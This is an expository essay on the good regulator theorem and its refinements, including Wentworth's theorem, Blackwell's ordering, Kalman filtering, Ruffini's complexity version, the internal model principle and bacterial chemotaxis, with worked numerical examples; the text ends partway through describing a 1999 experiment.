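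*A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems* (2025) credits Conant and Ashby with the view that every good regulator contains a good approximation of its system. One of the paper's examples is Daisyworld, James Lovelock's imaginary planet, where the growth of daisies keeps the temperature steady. The paper describes this regulation as closer to a dynamic equilibrium than to a global optimum, but the 1970 proof covers only the global optimum.

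In his commentary for the Santa Fe Institute, Crutchfield defends the paper in a way that depends less on the claim in its title. He connects it with later work in nonlinear dynamics, information theory and computational mechanics, a theory of how natural processes store and use information. In his view, the main lesson of twentieth-century mathematics and physics is that prediction and design are inherently difficult, as chaotic systems show. On this account, the paper was an early attempt at a problem that researchers now have better tools for.

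Some recent authors also treat the theorem as a starting point. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) calls it "the classical statement" of the claim that agents need world models, then moves on to newer theorems with different assumptions. Li and colleagues write that the spirit of the 1970 paper has inspired many people, and they use its idea of defining a model by isomorphism as a reference point for their own definition. But they see no immediate use for the theorem in studying neural networks, because its premises are "highly unlikely to hold in real-world settings".

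## When a regulator must store information about the system

A regulator can satisfy Conant and Ashby's definition of a model without storing anything, because the definition only requires it to take the same action whenever the system is in the same state. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth looks for conditions under which a regulator has to store information that deserves the name "model". In his setup, the regulator learns something about the system, can keep only a summary of it, and later finds out what its task is.

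### From the state to the posterior

Wentworth begins by replacing entropy with *expected utility*. Each outcome gets a number for how desirable it is, and the regulator maximizes the average. The regulator also no longer sees the system's state S. It sees an input X, such as a barometer reading, that bears on S. For each input x it chooses the action r that maximizes

Σ P(s|x) U(r, s), summed over the states s,

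where U(r, s) is the average utility of action r in state s. The input appears in this sum only through P(s|x), the posterior. If a falling barometer and a red dawn both give a 40% chance of rain, they pose the same problem, and an action that is best after one is best after the other. A regulator that still responded to them differently would have what Wentworth calls unnecessary complexity. So the action of the simplest optimal regulator is a function of the posterior. This covers the regulator with the 90% reliable sensor, whose action was not a function of the state. When the input reveals the state completely, the 1970 conclusion comes back.

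Wentworth was unsure whether the result also holds for minimum entropy. A regulator that maximizes expected utility can solve the problem for each input separately, but one that minimizes entropy cannot, because the best response to one input depends on which outcomes the other inputs lead to. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, a post from January 2025, addresses this question.

Suppose that two inputs give the same posterior, but the regulator's responses to them lead to different distributions of outcomes. The regulator could instead use either response for both inputs. Its current overall distribution is a weighted average of the two that these changes would produce. Because entropy is strictly concave, at least one of the changes must lower the entropy of the outcomes. An optimal regulator therefore produces the same distribution of outcomes for inputs with the same posterior,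 and the simplest optimal regulator also takes the same action for them.

*A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* points out that this result and Wentworth's first repair, like the 1970 theorem, do not show how the regulator works internally.

### Two observations and an unknown task

Wentworth's main theorem constrains one part of the inside, the memory. Events happen in this order:

1. The regulator observes X.
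2. It stores a summary M of X and loses X itself.
3. It observes Y, which determines the task, meaning how actions and states lead to outcomes.
4. It chooses its action R from M and Y alone.

Suppose the regulator observes the evening sky, where thin and thick cloud are equally likely. The chance of rain the next day is 0.3 after thin cloud and 0.4 after thick cloud. By morning the regulator has only the note it made, and someone then offers it a bet.

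The first kind of bet pays 1 if it rains and loses 1 if it doesn't, so it is worth taking when the chance of rain is above 0.5. The regulator should decline it whichever sky it saw. If this is the only bet ever offered, the note can be blank.

The second kind of bet pays 13 if it rains and loses 7 if it doesn't. If the chance of rain is p, the bet is worth 13p − 7(1 − p) = 20p − 7 on average, which is positive when p is above 0.35. It is worth −1 after thin cloud and +1 after thick cloud. If this bet might be offered, an optimal regulator must distinguish the two evenings, so the note must contain one bit. A regulator without the note would know only that the chance of rain averages 0.35, which makes the bet worth 0. With the note, it can accept only after thick cloud and gain 0.5 on average each time the bet is offered.

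If there is a third kind of evening, with a halo around the moon, that also means a 0.4 chance of rain, the note should not distinguish the halo from thick cloud, because no bet on the weather would call for different responses to them.

Wentworth's theorem generalizes the example. It has four conditions:

- The regulator's decisions maximize expected utility exactly.
- Information arrives in two rounds, and the regulator must keep what it needs from the first round until it acts.
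- M contains as little information as optimal decisions allow.
- For any two values of X that give different posteriors, there is at least one value of Y for which the best action differs.

The set-up also assumes that X affects the outcome only through S, and that Y is independent of both, so the offer of a bet gives no information about the weather. The proof further assumes that the variables have finitely many values and that the optimal strategy is unique, where a *strategy* is a rule that gives an action for each possible Y. Wentworth says the conclusion still holds when there are several optimal strategies, because a regulator that minimizes its stored information will use the same one wherever it can.

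The proof takes four steps.

1. If x and x′ give the same posterior, they pose the same problem for every Y. The optimal strategy is unique, so it is the same for both.
2. If x and x′ give different posteriors, the fourth condition provides some Y for which the best actions differ. The two strategies are therefore different.
3. When Y arrives, the regulator has only M left from the first round, so M must determine the strategy. Values of X with different posteriors must therefore have different summaries.
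4. Separating values of X that have the same posterior would add information without improving any decision. A minimal M does not separate them.

So M(x) = M(x′) exactly when P(s|x) = P(s|x′) for every state s. Wentworth calls M isomorphic to the posterior, which is correct here because summaries and posteriors correspond one-to-one.

The fourth condition may look demanding, but some set of bets always meets it. Take two different posteriors p and p′, and offer a bet that pays

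p(s) − p′(s) − c in state s, where c = ½ Σ (p(s)² − p′(s)²).

The bet's average value is ½ Σ (p(s) − p′(s))² under p, which is positive, and the negative of that under p′. If the chance of rain is 0.4 under p and 0.3 under p′, the formula gives +0.13 for rain and −0.07 for dry weather, which is the second bet in the example at a hundredth of the stakes. One such bet for each pair of posteriors is enough.

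*Natural Abstraction* (2023) gives a second proof of the theorem, based on which summary of an observation lets an agent do its best under every possible utility function. If there are fewer summaries than distinct posteriors, two observations with different posteriors must share a summary, and there is always a utility function for which this lowers the agent's expected utility.

### Relaxing the conditions

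If storage is unlimited, the regulator can keep a photograph of the sky. The photograph determines the posterior, but so does any complete record of the observation, and most people wouldn't call such a record a model of tomorrow's weather. The third condition requires the regulator to group observations by what they imply about the system.

If there are few tasks, M can be much coarser than the posterior. For a single fixed task, M needs to record only which action has the highest expected utility, so the theorem does not conflict with model-free reinforcement learning.

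The first condition is the least realistic. Suppose someone offers the second bet on only one morning in a hundred. The note is worth 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 per day. A regulator that skipped the note would store nothing and still be very nearly optimal, and the theorem does not apply to it.

A bound that Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd proved does cover imperfect regulators. It compares a regulator with "blind" ones, whose actions are independent of the system's state:

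entropy reduction ≤ best blind reduction + I(S; R),

where I(S; R) is the number of bits that the action carries about the initial state, and the best blind reduction is the largest that any blind regulator achieves from any starting distribution. Imagine a dial with eight equally likely positions, which the regulator can turn by any amount. Turning it blindly never lowers the entropy. To bring the entropy down from 3 bits to 1, the regulator's action must therefore carry at least 2 bits about where the dial started. But if the system settles down by itself, as an unheated house drifts toward the temperature outside, the blind term is large and the bound may require no information at all.

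Some readers have applied Wentworth's theorem to neural networks. The training data is X, the network's weights are M, and an input that arrives after training is Y. On this reading, a network trained on a sufficiently varied task should store a model of its world. The analogy is only suggestive, because ordinary training neither reaches the optimum nor minimizes the information in the weights. Without the third condition, even an optimal network could store the posterior by memorizing its data, as the photograph does.

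### Where the posterior is

Wentworth concludes that M "definitely has to store exactly the posterior". *Natural Abstraction* disputes this. In the example, M is a single bit, perhaps a chalk mark on a door. If the chances under thin and thick cloud were 0.2 and 0.9 instead, the same mark would work. It distinguishes the two kinds of evening but does not record the numbers 0.3 and 0.4.

The posterior affects the regulator's strategy. After thick cloud, the regulator accepts a bet if the break-even chance is below 0.4 and declines if it is above 0.4. Someone who knew both the mark and the strategy for a wide enough range of bets could work out the posterior. The mark has to depend on the evening's observation, but a designer could have built in the strategy years earlier. So the regulator as a whole must contain the posterior, but its memory of a particular evening need only contain an arbitrary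 label for it.

The objection seems right to me as a matter of mathematics, and it leaves the one-to-one correspondence intact.

This matters mainly to people trying to find the model by inspecting a device. If they looked only at its memory, without learning how the device uses it, they would see labels but no probabilities.

The theorem also describes only a memory large enough for optimal decisions. When memory is smaller than that, a slight increase in its size can completely change what the regulator should store. *Natural Abstraction* gives an example of an environment with two independent features, one with four possible values and the other with five. The regulator succeeds if its action matches either value, but an action aimed at the four-valued feature fails 1% of the time even when it matches. With room for four summaries, the regulator should track the four-valued feature and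 succeed 99% of the time, since four summaries cover only 80% of the cases of the five-valued feature. With room for five, it should track only the five-valued feature and always succeed.

### Blackwell's ordering

The theorem is closely related to a result the statistician David Blackwell published in the early 1950s. Blackwell used *experiment* to mean any source of signals whose probabilities depend on the state of the world. One experiment is a *garbling* of another if someone could produce its signals by randomly altering the other's signals without looking at the state. He proved that one experiment is at least as good as another for every decision-maker exactly when the second is a garbling of the first. In Whitmeyer's (2024) description, an expected-utility maximizer gets higher welfare from the higher-ranked experiment.

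Suppose the chalk mark is wrong 10% of the time. The chance of rain is then 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.39 after one mark and 0.31 after the other, so the errors pull 0.4 and 0.3 toward their average. This follows the general rule in QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* that more informative experiments produce more dispersed posteriors. The second bet is now worth 0.8 after the mark that gives the higher chance of rain, so the note gains the regulator 0.4 per offer instead of 0.5. No bet on the weather would make the error-prone note more valuable than the accurate one.

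*Natural Abstraction* extends Blackwell's theorem to summaries of an observation that matters only through the system's state. One summary is at least as good as another for every utility function exactly when the second, as a signal about the state, is a garbling of the first. Wentworth's M is the smallest summary that ranks at least as high as all the others. Counting bits is not enough to establish this ranking. A note with three bits about the wind and none about the rain contains more information than the chalk mark but is useless to someone betting on rain.

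### Linear systems with Gaussian noise

The optimal regulator's memory has a known explicit form when the system is linear, the noise is Gaussian (it follows the bell curve), and the cost is quadratic.

Let x be a room's temperature minus its thermostat setting, in degrees. Each hour the heating system changes x by an amount u, and the weather adds a random amount with variance 1. A thermometer reads y, which is x plus an error with variance 2. The controller must minimize the long-run average of x² + 6u², which balances comfort against fuel use.

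The optimal controller has two parts. The first is a *Kalman filter*, which maintains an estimate of x. Each hour it predicts x from its last estimate and the last action, then corrects the prediction using the new reading. With these variances, the best estimate is halfway between the prediction and the reading. The second part is a *gain*, a fixed number that is multiplied by the estimate to give the action. With these costs, the best action is u = −m/3, where m is the estimate. Engineers can calculate the filter without knowing the costs and the gain without knowing the noise.

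After an action of −m/3, the predicted value is 2m/3. Going halfway from there to the next reading gives

new m = m/3 + y/2.

The controller stores only one number, the posterior mean m. Once the filter has settled, the posterior each hour is a normal distribution with mean m and variance 1. The controller has to store m because it changes with the readings. The variance stays constant, and the designer accounted for it when calculating the constants.

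The controller could instead store n = 2m, with new n = n/3 + y and u = −n/6, and its actions would be the same. In larger systems too, any two optimal controllers with the smallest possible memory store the same number of variables, and an invertible linear change of coordinates turns one into the other. This is the linear counterpart of Wentworth's one-to-one correspondence.

The example also supports the objection about the posterior. If both variances were ten times as large, the best correction would still be halfway, so the controller would be the same, but the posterior variance would rise from 1 to 10. With a single cost function, even the memory and the strategy together do not determine the posterior.

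All of this assumes that the designer's equations are right. The room controller's loop stays stable even if the heating is nearly 16 times as strong as the designer assumed. For controllers that observe the state directly, engineers had proved that in continuous time the loop stays stable as long as the actuator is more than half as strong as assumed. In 1978 John Doyle showed that no such guarantee exists when a Kalman filter estimates the state. He constructed a system with two variables in which, for a suitable cost function and noise, an arbitrarily small error in the actuator's assumed strength makes the loop unstable. A controller can therefore store exactly what optimal control requires and still become unstable when the real system differs slightly from the equations.

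### Information without probabilities

Wentworth's theorem and the Kalman filter both need a probability for each state of the system. Ruffini does without them by treating the world W and the regulator R as two computer programs that exchange symbols for a fixed number of steps. If K stands for algorithmic complexity, the information that world and regulator share is

I(W:R) = K(W) + K(R) − K(W, R),

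the number of bits saved by describing them together. Ruffini says that R contains a model of W if this number is positive, apart from small logarithmic terms. R need not contain a working copy of W.

Let a be the complexity of the world's record with the regulator on, and b its complexity with the regulator off. A good regulator in Ruffini's sense has a positive gap, Δ = b − a. The main theorem, in the version of October 2025, is that

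P(W, R | record) ≤ C · 2^(I(W:R) − Δ),

where C is a constant. (The journal *Entropy* published a revised version of Ruffini's paper in February 2026.) The probability here is a degree of belief about which programs produced the record. Before seeing the record, an observer gives each program of length n the probability 2^(−n), so shorter explanations are likelier.

The derivation starts from the probability of a pair (W, R) given the record, which is about 2^(a − K(W, R)). Running W with the regulator off produces the other record, so K(W) must be at least b, up to a constant. Substituting K(W) + K(R) − I(W:R) for K(W, R) and applying this bound gives the theorem with an extra factor of 2^(−K(R)), which Ruffini drops because it is never greater than 1.

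K is not computable, so Ruffini suggests running a compression program such as gzip on the two records and comparing the compressed lengths. He counts an on-off thermostat as having a very compressed model of the room and its surroundings, because its behaviour reflects the fact that heating raises the temperature and that the weather changes slowly. He adds that a regulator behaves as if it were minimizing the complexity of the record, though it need not calculate that complexity.

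Ruffini takes the theorem to show that a regulator with a large gap is exponentially unlikely to share little information with its world. The factor he drops undermines this reading. A regulator cannot share more information than it contains, so I(W:R) is at most about K(R), and the K(R) term offsets any gain from shared information. With the factor restored, the probability of any world-regulator pair is at most roughly C · 2^(−Δ), however much information the two share.

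A tap that drips in a complicated rhythm can be regulated by holding its valve shut. This regulator is a very short program. It makes the record trivial, so the gap is large, but it shares almost no information with the rhythm it suppresses. Each rhythm with a complexity of b bits has a probability of about 2^(−b), but there are roughly 2^b such rhythms, so their combined probability does not shrink exponentially as the gap grows. Ruffini's theorem limits the probability of each pair separately, but he infers a limit on all the low-information pairs together without adding up their probabilities.

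## The internal model principle for linear feedback control

The room controller that combines a Kalman filter with a gain is optimal when the weather pushes the temperature up and down at random. Suppose that a cold spell also lowers the temperature by half a degree every hour. The controller heats only when it estimates that the room is too cold, and it can replace the lost half degree every hour only if its estimate stays 1.5 degrees below the target. With its fixed constants, this happens only if the thermometer reads 2 degrees below the target on average. The room therefore stays about 2 degrees too cold until the cold spell ends.

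The internal model principle specifies what a controller must contain to bring a lasting error to exactly zero. Francis and Wonham proved it for linear systems in *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators* (1975) and returned to it in *The internal model principle of control theory* (1976).

### Conditions and conclusion

In the theorem, an autonomous process called the *exosystem* generates the disturbances or reference signals. The exosystem d′ = 0 generates constant disturbances, and d″ = −d generates sine waves with a period of 2π hours. The designer knows the equation, and therefore the kind of signal, but not the signal's size or, for a wave, its timing.

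The theorem has five conditions:

- The plant and the controller are linear, with constant coefficients.
- The exosystem is linear, its equation is known, and its signals do not die away by themselves.
- The closed loop is stable, so without outside signals everything returns to rest.
- The error goes to zero in the long run, whatever the size of the signals.
- Stability and zero error both survive small changes in the system's parameters. This is *robust regulation*, which Francis and Wonham called structural stability.

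The conclusion is that the controller must act on the error itself and must contain, inside the feedback loop, a copy of the exosystem's dynamics for each regulated output. Error feedback is thus a result in the 1975 paper, but some later versions assume it. In *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, Wonham (2018) states that if the controller uses error feedback, perfect regulation alone implies an internal model. Without that assumption, regulation that is both perfect and robust implies error feedback and an internal model.

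Paunonen and Pohjolainen (2014), in *The Internal Model Principle for Systems with Unbounded Control and Observation*, credit Francis, Wonham and Edward Davison with the theorem that a stabilizing feedback controller achieves robust regulation if and only if it contains a suitable internal model. A designer can therefore build in the internal model first and then choose the rest of the controller to make the loop stable. Paunonen and Pohjolainen extended the theorem to a larger class of linear systems with infinitely many state variables. The temperature along a metal rod is a system of this kind.

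The copy is a model of the disturbance or reference signal and not of the plant. An example makes this clear.

### A room with a steady disturbance

Let x be how far a room is above its set temperature, in degrees, and measure time in hours. Let u be the effect of the heating and cooling system and d the effect of the outside world:

x′ = −x + u + d.

The term −x means that the room drifts back to its setting if nothing disturbs it. With d = 1 and no control, the room ends up 1 degree too warm.

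A controller that reacts only to the current error might use u = −9x. Then x′ = −10x + d, and with d = 1 the room settles at x = 0.1. The controller needs this error to keep cooling. A gain of 99 would reduce the error to 0.01, but no finite gain would remove it. A high gain also amplifies the thermometer's noise and can make a loop with delays oscillate.

Now let the controller also keep a running total q of the error, with q′ = x, and use

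u = −9x − 10q.

While the room is too warm, q grows and the cooling increases. The loop can settle only when q stops changing, which requires x = 0. At that point u must equal −1, so q has settled at 0.1. With d = 2, q would settle at 0.2. Engineers call this *integral control*, the "I" in the widely used PID controller. Biologists have also found it in bacteria.

The running total q is the internal model. When the error is zero, q′ = 0, which has the same form as the exosystem's equation for a constant disturbance.

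The same controller does not eliminate a disturbance that varies. Differentiating the room's equation and substituting for u gives

x″ + 10x′ + 10x = d′.

If d = sin t, the long-run error is also a wave of frequency 1, so x″ = −x and the equation becomes 9x + 10x′ = cos t. The waves x and x′ have the same amplitude and are a quarter of a cycle apart, so the amplitude of x is 1/√(9² + 10²), or about 0.074. An oscillator removes this error. Give the controller two more variables, p and r, with

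p′ = r, r′ = −p + x,

and let u = −9x − 10q − 10r. When the error is zero, r″ = −r, which is the exosystem's equation for the wave. In the long run r becomes 0.1 sin t, the control cancels the disturbance, and x goes to 0.

The table gives the size of the long-run error, which for a wave is its amplitude.

| Controller | d = 1 | d = sin t | d = sin 2t |
|---|---|---|---|
| u = −9x | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.098 |
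| with the integral | 0 | 0.074 | 0.096 |
| with the integral and the oscillator | 0 | 0 | 0.072 |

Each added part removes exactly the kind of disturbance whose equation it copies and makes only a modest difference to the others.

None of these controllers contains a copy of the room. If the room drifted back to its setting twice as fast, so that x′ = −2x + u + d, the same three controllers would still keep the loop stable, and the zeros in the table would not change. The designer has to know something about the room to choose gains that keep the loop stable, but the same gains would do so for many different rooms.

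The internal model can even have more variables than the plant. In *On Internal Model Compensation for General Regulator Problems*, Colaneri, Incremona and Mirkin design a controller for an electric motor whose shaft must hold its angle against a varying torque. Two variables describe the motor, its angle and its speed. The torque has a constant part and waves of two frequencies, so the internal model needs five variables, one for the constant and two for each wave. A controller of the usual design would need twelve variables in total. Theirs needs seven, five of which still belong to the model of the torque.

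### Why the copy must be in the controller

If x stays at zero, x′ is also zero, and the room's equation reduces to u = −d. The controller must therefore keep producing −d while its only input, x, is zero. To do this for a disturbance of any size, some part of the controller must obey the same equation as d.

Engineers usually make the argument with frequencies, which also shows where robustness comes in. In the long run, a stable linear loop turns a sine wave into another sine wave of the same frequency, perhaps with a different size and timing. Write the plant's response to its input as a ratio of polynomials b(s)/a(s), and the controller's as −k(s)/m(s). For the room, b/a = 1/(s + 1). For the controller with the integral, k/m = 9 + 10/s = (9s + 10)/s. Solving for the error gives

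x = [b·m / (a·m + b·k)] d.

Setting s = 0 gives the response to a constant, and setting s = iω, where i is the square root of −1, gives the response to a wave of frequency ω. Because the loop is stable, the denominator isn't zero at these points, so the error vanishes exactly when b·m = 0 there. With the integral, the fraction is s/(s² + 10s + 10), which is zero at s = 0 but not at s = i. The oscillator adds a factor of s² + 1 to the numerator, which is zero at s = i.

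So either the plant blocks the disturbance's frequency, with b = 0, or the controller does, with m = 0. Plants can do the blocking. If an engineer attaches a small weight to a vibrating machine with a nearly frictionless spring, and tunes the spring to the frequency of the vibration, the weight swings and the machine stands almost still. But if the spring then stiffens a little, the blocked frequency moves and the vibration returns. Robust regulation cannot depend on such an exact match in the plant, so the controller must have m = 0 at the disturbance's frequency. This means that some part of it can oscillate at that frequency with no input. (One could also count the weight and spring as the regulator. They are then a mechanical internal model, since by themselves they would swing at the frequency of the vibration.)

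Reference signals differ slightly, because the error in following them vanishes when a·m = 0, so the plant's own dynamics can help. Suppose a motor turns at a speed proportional to its input, and the controller sets the input to nine times the difference between the target angle and the actual angle. The shaft stops exactly at the target without an integral in the controller, because the angle is itself the integral of the speed. If a weak spring pulls the shaft back toward zero at a rate of a tenth of its angle, the shaft stops about 1.1% short. An engineer who is sure that no such spring exists can leave out the integral. The principle's conclusion therefore depends on which changes in the plant one allows for, and Francis and Wonham's abstract limits the result to small perturbations "of specified types".

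*Robust Regulation of MIMO systems* (2017) notes that the conclusion can also be too strong when there are only disturbances to reject, because the proof of necessity uses reference signals. Colaneri and colleagues give an example with their motor, whose controller measures the shaft's speed as well as its angle. If the controller only has to reject a wave in the torque, the oscillator can act on the speed measurement alone. A wave in the angle always comes with a wave in the speed, so removing the wave in the speed also removes the one in the angle. The controller still contains a copy of the disturbance's dynamics, but the copy doesn't act on the regulated error.

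### Regulation that survives a weak actuator

Suppose the room's controller could measure d and use feedforward, setting u = −d. The equation becomes x′ = −x, so the error goes to zero for every disturbance. The controller needs no internal model, since a wire from the sensor to the cooling system is enough.

If the actuator is 10% weaker than the designer assumed, the equation becomes x′ = −x + 0.1d. With d = 1 the error is 0.1, the same as with the simple feedback controller. When the integral controller has the same weak actuator, q rises from 0.1 to 0.111 and the error still goes to zero. For this room, the error goes to zero with this controller at any actuator strength greater than zero.

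The value of q thus depends on both the disturbance and the actuator, so one cannot calculate d from q without knowing the actuator's strength. The internal model copies the rule by which the disturbance changes, and feedback adjusts the model's state until the error is gone.

Engineers often use feedforward and feedback together. With the weak actuator, combining them as u = −9x − d leaves an error of 0.011, about a ninth of what either method leaves on its own.

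Robustness also explains why the controller needs a separate copy for each output. *Controller Design for Robust Output Regulation of Regular Linear Systems* (2015) calls this a "p-copy" internal model, where p is the number of regulated outputs. Suppose two identical rooms both receive d = 1. Each has its own cooling system, but they share a single running total, with q′ = x₁ + x₂, and the controls are u₁ = −9x₁ − 10q and u₂ = −9x₂ − 10q. One integral is enough because the rooms behave identically, so when their errors sum to zero, each error is zero. But if the second room's actuator becomes 10% weaker, the total stops changing once the errors cancel, which leaves the first room 0.0055 degrees too cool and the second 0.0055 degrees too warm. With a separate integral for each room, both errors go to zero again.

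*Output Regulation of Linear Systems with Non-periodic Non-smooth Exogenous Signals* (2025) reports a similar gap for signals that change abruptly and never repeat. An error-feedback controller designed for the plant's nominal parameters normally fails when the parameters change, because the input that holds the error at zero changes with them. A robust controller must be able to generate that input for every parameter value in the allowed range.

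This robustness does not extend to changes in the exosystem. The oscillator in the room's controller has a frequency of 1. If the disturbance is sin 1.1t, the controller leaves an error of about 0.016, compared with 0.078 without the oscillator. An internal model with a slightly wrong frequency can therefore reduce the error, but eliminating it requires the exact frequency. Constant disturbances are easier to handle because adding an integral doesn't require choosing a frequency. When designers don't know the frequency, they can use adaptive controllers, which adjust their internal models as they run.

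### Nonlinear systems

*About Robustness of Control Systems Embedding an Internal Model* (Bin, Astolfi and Marconi, 2020) gives an intuitive reason for the robustness in the linear theorem. A linear plant never creates new frequencies, so as long as the loop stays stable when the plant's parameters change, it still oscillates only at the exosystem's frequencies, and the same internal model can still generate the input the plant needs.

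A nonlinear plant does create new frequencies. Suppose that the wave d = sin t affects the room as d + 0.1d³. Since sin³ t = (3 sin t − sin 3t)/4, the room receives

1.075 sin t − 0.025 sin 3t.

The controller's oscillator removes the first wave completely, but the second leaves an error with an amplitude of about 0.002. Another oscillator with a frequency of 3 would remove this error too. If the designer knows that the nonlinearity is a polynomial of limited degree, a limited number of oscillators is enough.

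In general, no fixed number is enough. Bin and colleagues proved this with a plant much like the room, where the disturbance is a sine wave of known frequency and the plant may differ from the designer's equation by an arbitrarily small continuous function of that wave. Such a function can add a constant and waves at N multiples of the original frequency, each with its own small sine and cosine amplitudes, which makes 2N + 1 independent numbers. To keep the error at zero, the controller must generate the opposite of the whole mixture with no input, and only its starting state can differ from one mixture to another. A smooth system with fewer than 2N + 1 variables cannot generate every such mixture. Since N has no upper limit, every smooth controller with a finite number of variables fails for some of these small changes to the plant, even though the designer knows the exosystem exactly.

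The proof does not cover discontinuous controllers or those with infinitely many variables, such as repetitive controllers, which can store a whole cycle of a periodic signal. Bin and colleagues expect that building such controllers in practice would involve approximations that make regulation inexact again. They conclude that engineers who want robustness in uncertain nonlinear systems should aim for approximate regulation.

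A weaker result holds for nonlinear plants. An oscillator driven at its own frequency swings more and more widely, so if the loop settles into a repeating pattern, the error driving the controller's oscillator cannot contain that frequency. Similarly, an integral can repeat from cycle to cycle only if the error averages zero over each cycle. This argument doesn't use the plant's equations. It requires only that the loop stay stable and settle into a pattern with the right period. For small constant disturbances and a plant close to the designer's equations, regulation remains exact, because the loop comes to rest and the integral stops changing only when the error is zero.

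*Data-driven harmonic output regulation of a class of nonlinear systems* (2024) applies the internal model principle to controller design. Its internal model has an integrator and several oscillators at multiples of the disturbance's fundamental frequency, because the plant's nonlinearities may generate those frequencies in the error. The designer chooses how many oscillators to include.

Exact regulation is still possible for particular classes of nonlinear systems. *Nonadaptive Output Regulation of Second-Order Nonlinear Uncertain Systems* (2025) notes that linear internal models do not work for nonlinear regulation and that each problem needs a system-specific approach. *Nonadaptive Learning in Robust Nonlinear Output Regulation* (2026) achieves exact regulation from any starting point for one such class, assuming that the exosystem generates only constants and sustained waves and that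 the plant's internal dynamics satisfy a stability condition. This does not contradict the impossibility proof, because that proof allows the plant to change by any small continuous function.

These results concern whether an internal model is sufficient for exact regulation. On whether one is necessary, the nonlinear results are closer to the linear theorem. Bianchin and Van Scoy (2025), in *Feedback Optimization of Dynamical Systems in Time-Varying Environments*, consider nonlinear plants that must stay at the operating point that minimizes a cost function while an unmeasured disturbance moves that point. Under their assumptions, an algorithm can track the point exactly if and only if it contains a copy of the disturbance's dynamics, possibly in different coordinates. Many existing algorithms of this type lack such a copy, and Bianchin and Van Scoy show that they are exact only when the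 disturbance is constant.

Bin and colleagues note that in nonlinear problems, the plant and the exosystem jointly determine the signals that the controller must reproduce. In the linear room, the oscillator's frequency came entirely from the outside world. The extra wave of frequency 3 arises from the way the nonlinear room responds to the disturbance, so a controller with a second oscillator of that frequency also reflects a fact about the room.

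### The principle and the 1970 theorem

The internal model principle and the good regulator theorem are separate results, and neither is a special case of the other, although people often describe the principle as the theorem restricted to differential equations. The room provides a counterexample in each direction.

The feedforward controller u = −d takes the same action whenever the disturbance has the same value. If d counts as part of the system's state, this controller is a model in Conant and Ashby's sense, but it has no internal model. The controller with the integral has an internal model but isn't a model in their sense, because it can act differently when the system is in the same state. When a disturbance of 1 first appears, x = 0, q = 0 and u = 0. Once the loop has settled, x is again 0 and d is still 1, but q = 0.1 and u = −1.

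The 1970 theorem concerns one fixed system, whereas Francis and Wonham required regulation to continue despite changes to the system. Ruffini compares the two results more carefully than is usual, writing that the internal model principle fills a "similar conceptual niche" in modern control theory and is precise within its scope.

The two theories differ on the value of feedback. Ashby's objection that some error must always get through is true of the integral controller at first, because the room warms up and the errors add up to 0.1 degree-hours before the loop settles. But q stores that total, and the controller then cancels the disturbance with no further error for as long as d stays the same. The internal model lets a controller cancel a perfectly regular disturbance completely. If the disturbance changes in a way that no exosystem describes, each change produces a new error, and Ashby's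 objection still applies.

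## Bacterial chemotaxis as a test of the internal model principle

If the internal model principle applies to cells, a cell that fully corrects for every lasting change in its surroundings must contain an integrator, a mechanism that adds up the error over time. Engineers know whether a controller they built contains one, but biologists must try to infer it from what the cell does. Biologists have examined this idea most closely in the swimming of the bacterium *Escherichia coli*.

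### How the bacterium steers

*E. coli* swims in nearly straight runs, separated by tumbles that leave it facing in a random direction. It cannot turn toward food, but it tumbles less often while the concentration of an attractant, such as the amino acid aspartate, is rising. Runs toward higher concentrations therefore last longer, and the cell drifts toward the source. This behaviour is called *chemotaxis*.

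Receptors in the cell's membrane bind the attractant. Active receptors cause the protein CheY to pick up phosphate groups, and CheY with a phosphate group makes the cell tumble. Attractant makes the receptors less active, and *Limits of Feedback Control in Bacterial Chemotaxis* reports that this takes less than a tenth of a second.

After attractant lowers a cell's tumbling rate, the rate climbs back to its old value while the attractant is still there. If the rate stayed low, a cell in uniformly rich water would keep swimming in whatever direction it was facing, and it could hardly tumble any less when it met a richer patch. Mutants that adapt only partially are very poor at climbing gradients, even when their usual tumbling rate is close to normal. Biologists call an exact return *perfect adaptation*. Xiao and Doyle call it *robust* perfect adaptation if it holds despite uncertainty about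 the system's parameters, and note that control engineers have long studied the same property as the rejection of constant disturbances.

### The Barkai–Leibler mechanism

Two enzymes make adaptation possible. CheR adds methyl groups to the receptors, which makes them more active, and CheB removes them. In older models the cell adapted exactly only if its reaction rates had finely tuned values. Barkai and Leibler (1997), in *Robustness in simple biochemical networks*, proposed a mechanism that needs no such tuning. It assumes that CheR always works at full speed and that CheB removes methyl groups only from active receptors.

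In their simplest version, only methylated receptors can be active. Let M be the number of methylated receptors and A the number of active ones. Then

M′ = V_R − V_B · A/(K + A),

where V_R and V_B are the top speeds of CheR and CheB, and K is the activity at which CheB works at half its top speed. The attractant does not appear in the equation. Provided that V_R is smaller than V_B, M stops changing only when A reaches

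A* = K·V_R/(V_B − V_R).

With V_R = 1, V_B = 3 and K = 2, for example, A* is 1, and adaptation proceeds as follows:

1. Before the attractant arrives, two receptors are methylated and half of them are active, so A = 1.
2. Attractant lowers the active fraction to a quarter. A drops to 0.5, and the cell tumbles less.
3. CheB now removes methyl groups at a rate of 3 × 0.5/2.5 = 0.6, while CheR still adds them at a rate of 1. M therefore rises.
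4. When M reaches 4, a quarter of 4 is 1, so A is back at its baseline with the attractant still present.

Changing an enzyme's speed moves the baseline, but the cell still returns to it. If V_R rises to 1.5, A* becomes 2 for every concentration of attractant. In simulations of a fuller model, Barkai and Leibler randomly changed all the parameters by a factor of two, and over 80% of the altered systems stayed within 15% of perfect adaptation. Adaptation time varied much more.

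The formula for A* depends on V_R and V_B only through their ratio. Single-cell measurements in *Direct Correlation between Motile Behavior and Protein Abundance in Single Cells* broadly agree, since the fraction of time a cell spends tumbling depended more on the ratio of CheR to CheB than on the amount of either. But the formula is too simple, because it implies equal fold changes in the two proteins, whereas shifting that fraction by 0.1 took about a 10-fold change in CheB and a 40-fold change in CheR.

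### The experiment of 1999

Alon, Surette, Barkai and Leibler tested the prediction in living cells. They changed the amounts of the chemotaxis proteins, added a saturating dose of aspartate, and measured tumbling from video recordings of swimming bacteria. They defined precision as the steady tumbling rate without aspartate divided by the rate after adaptation, so exact adaptation gives 1.

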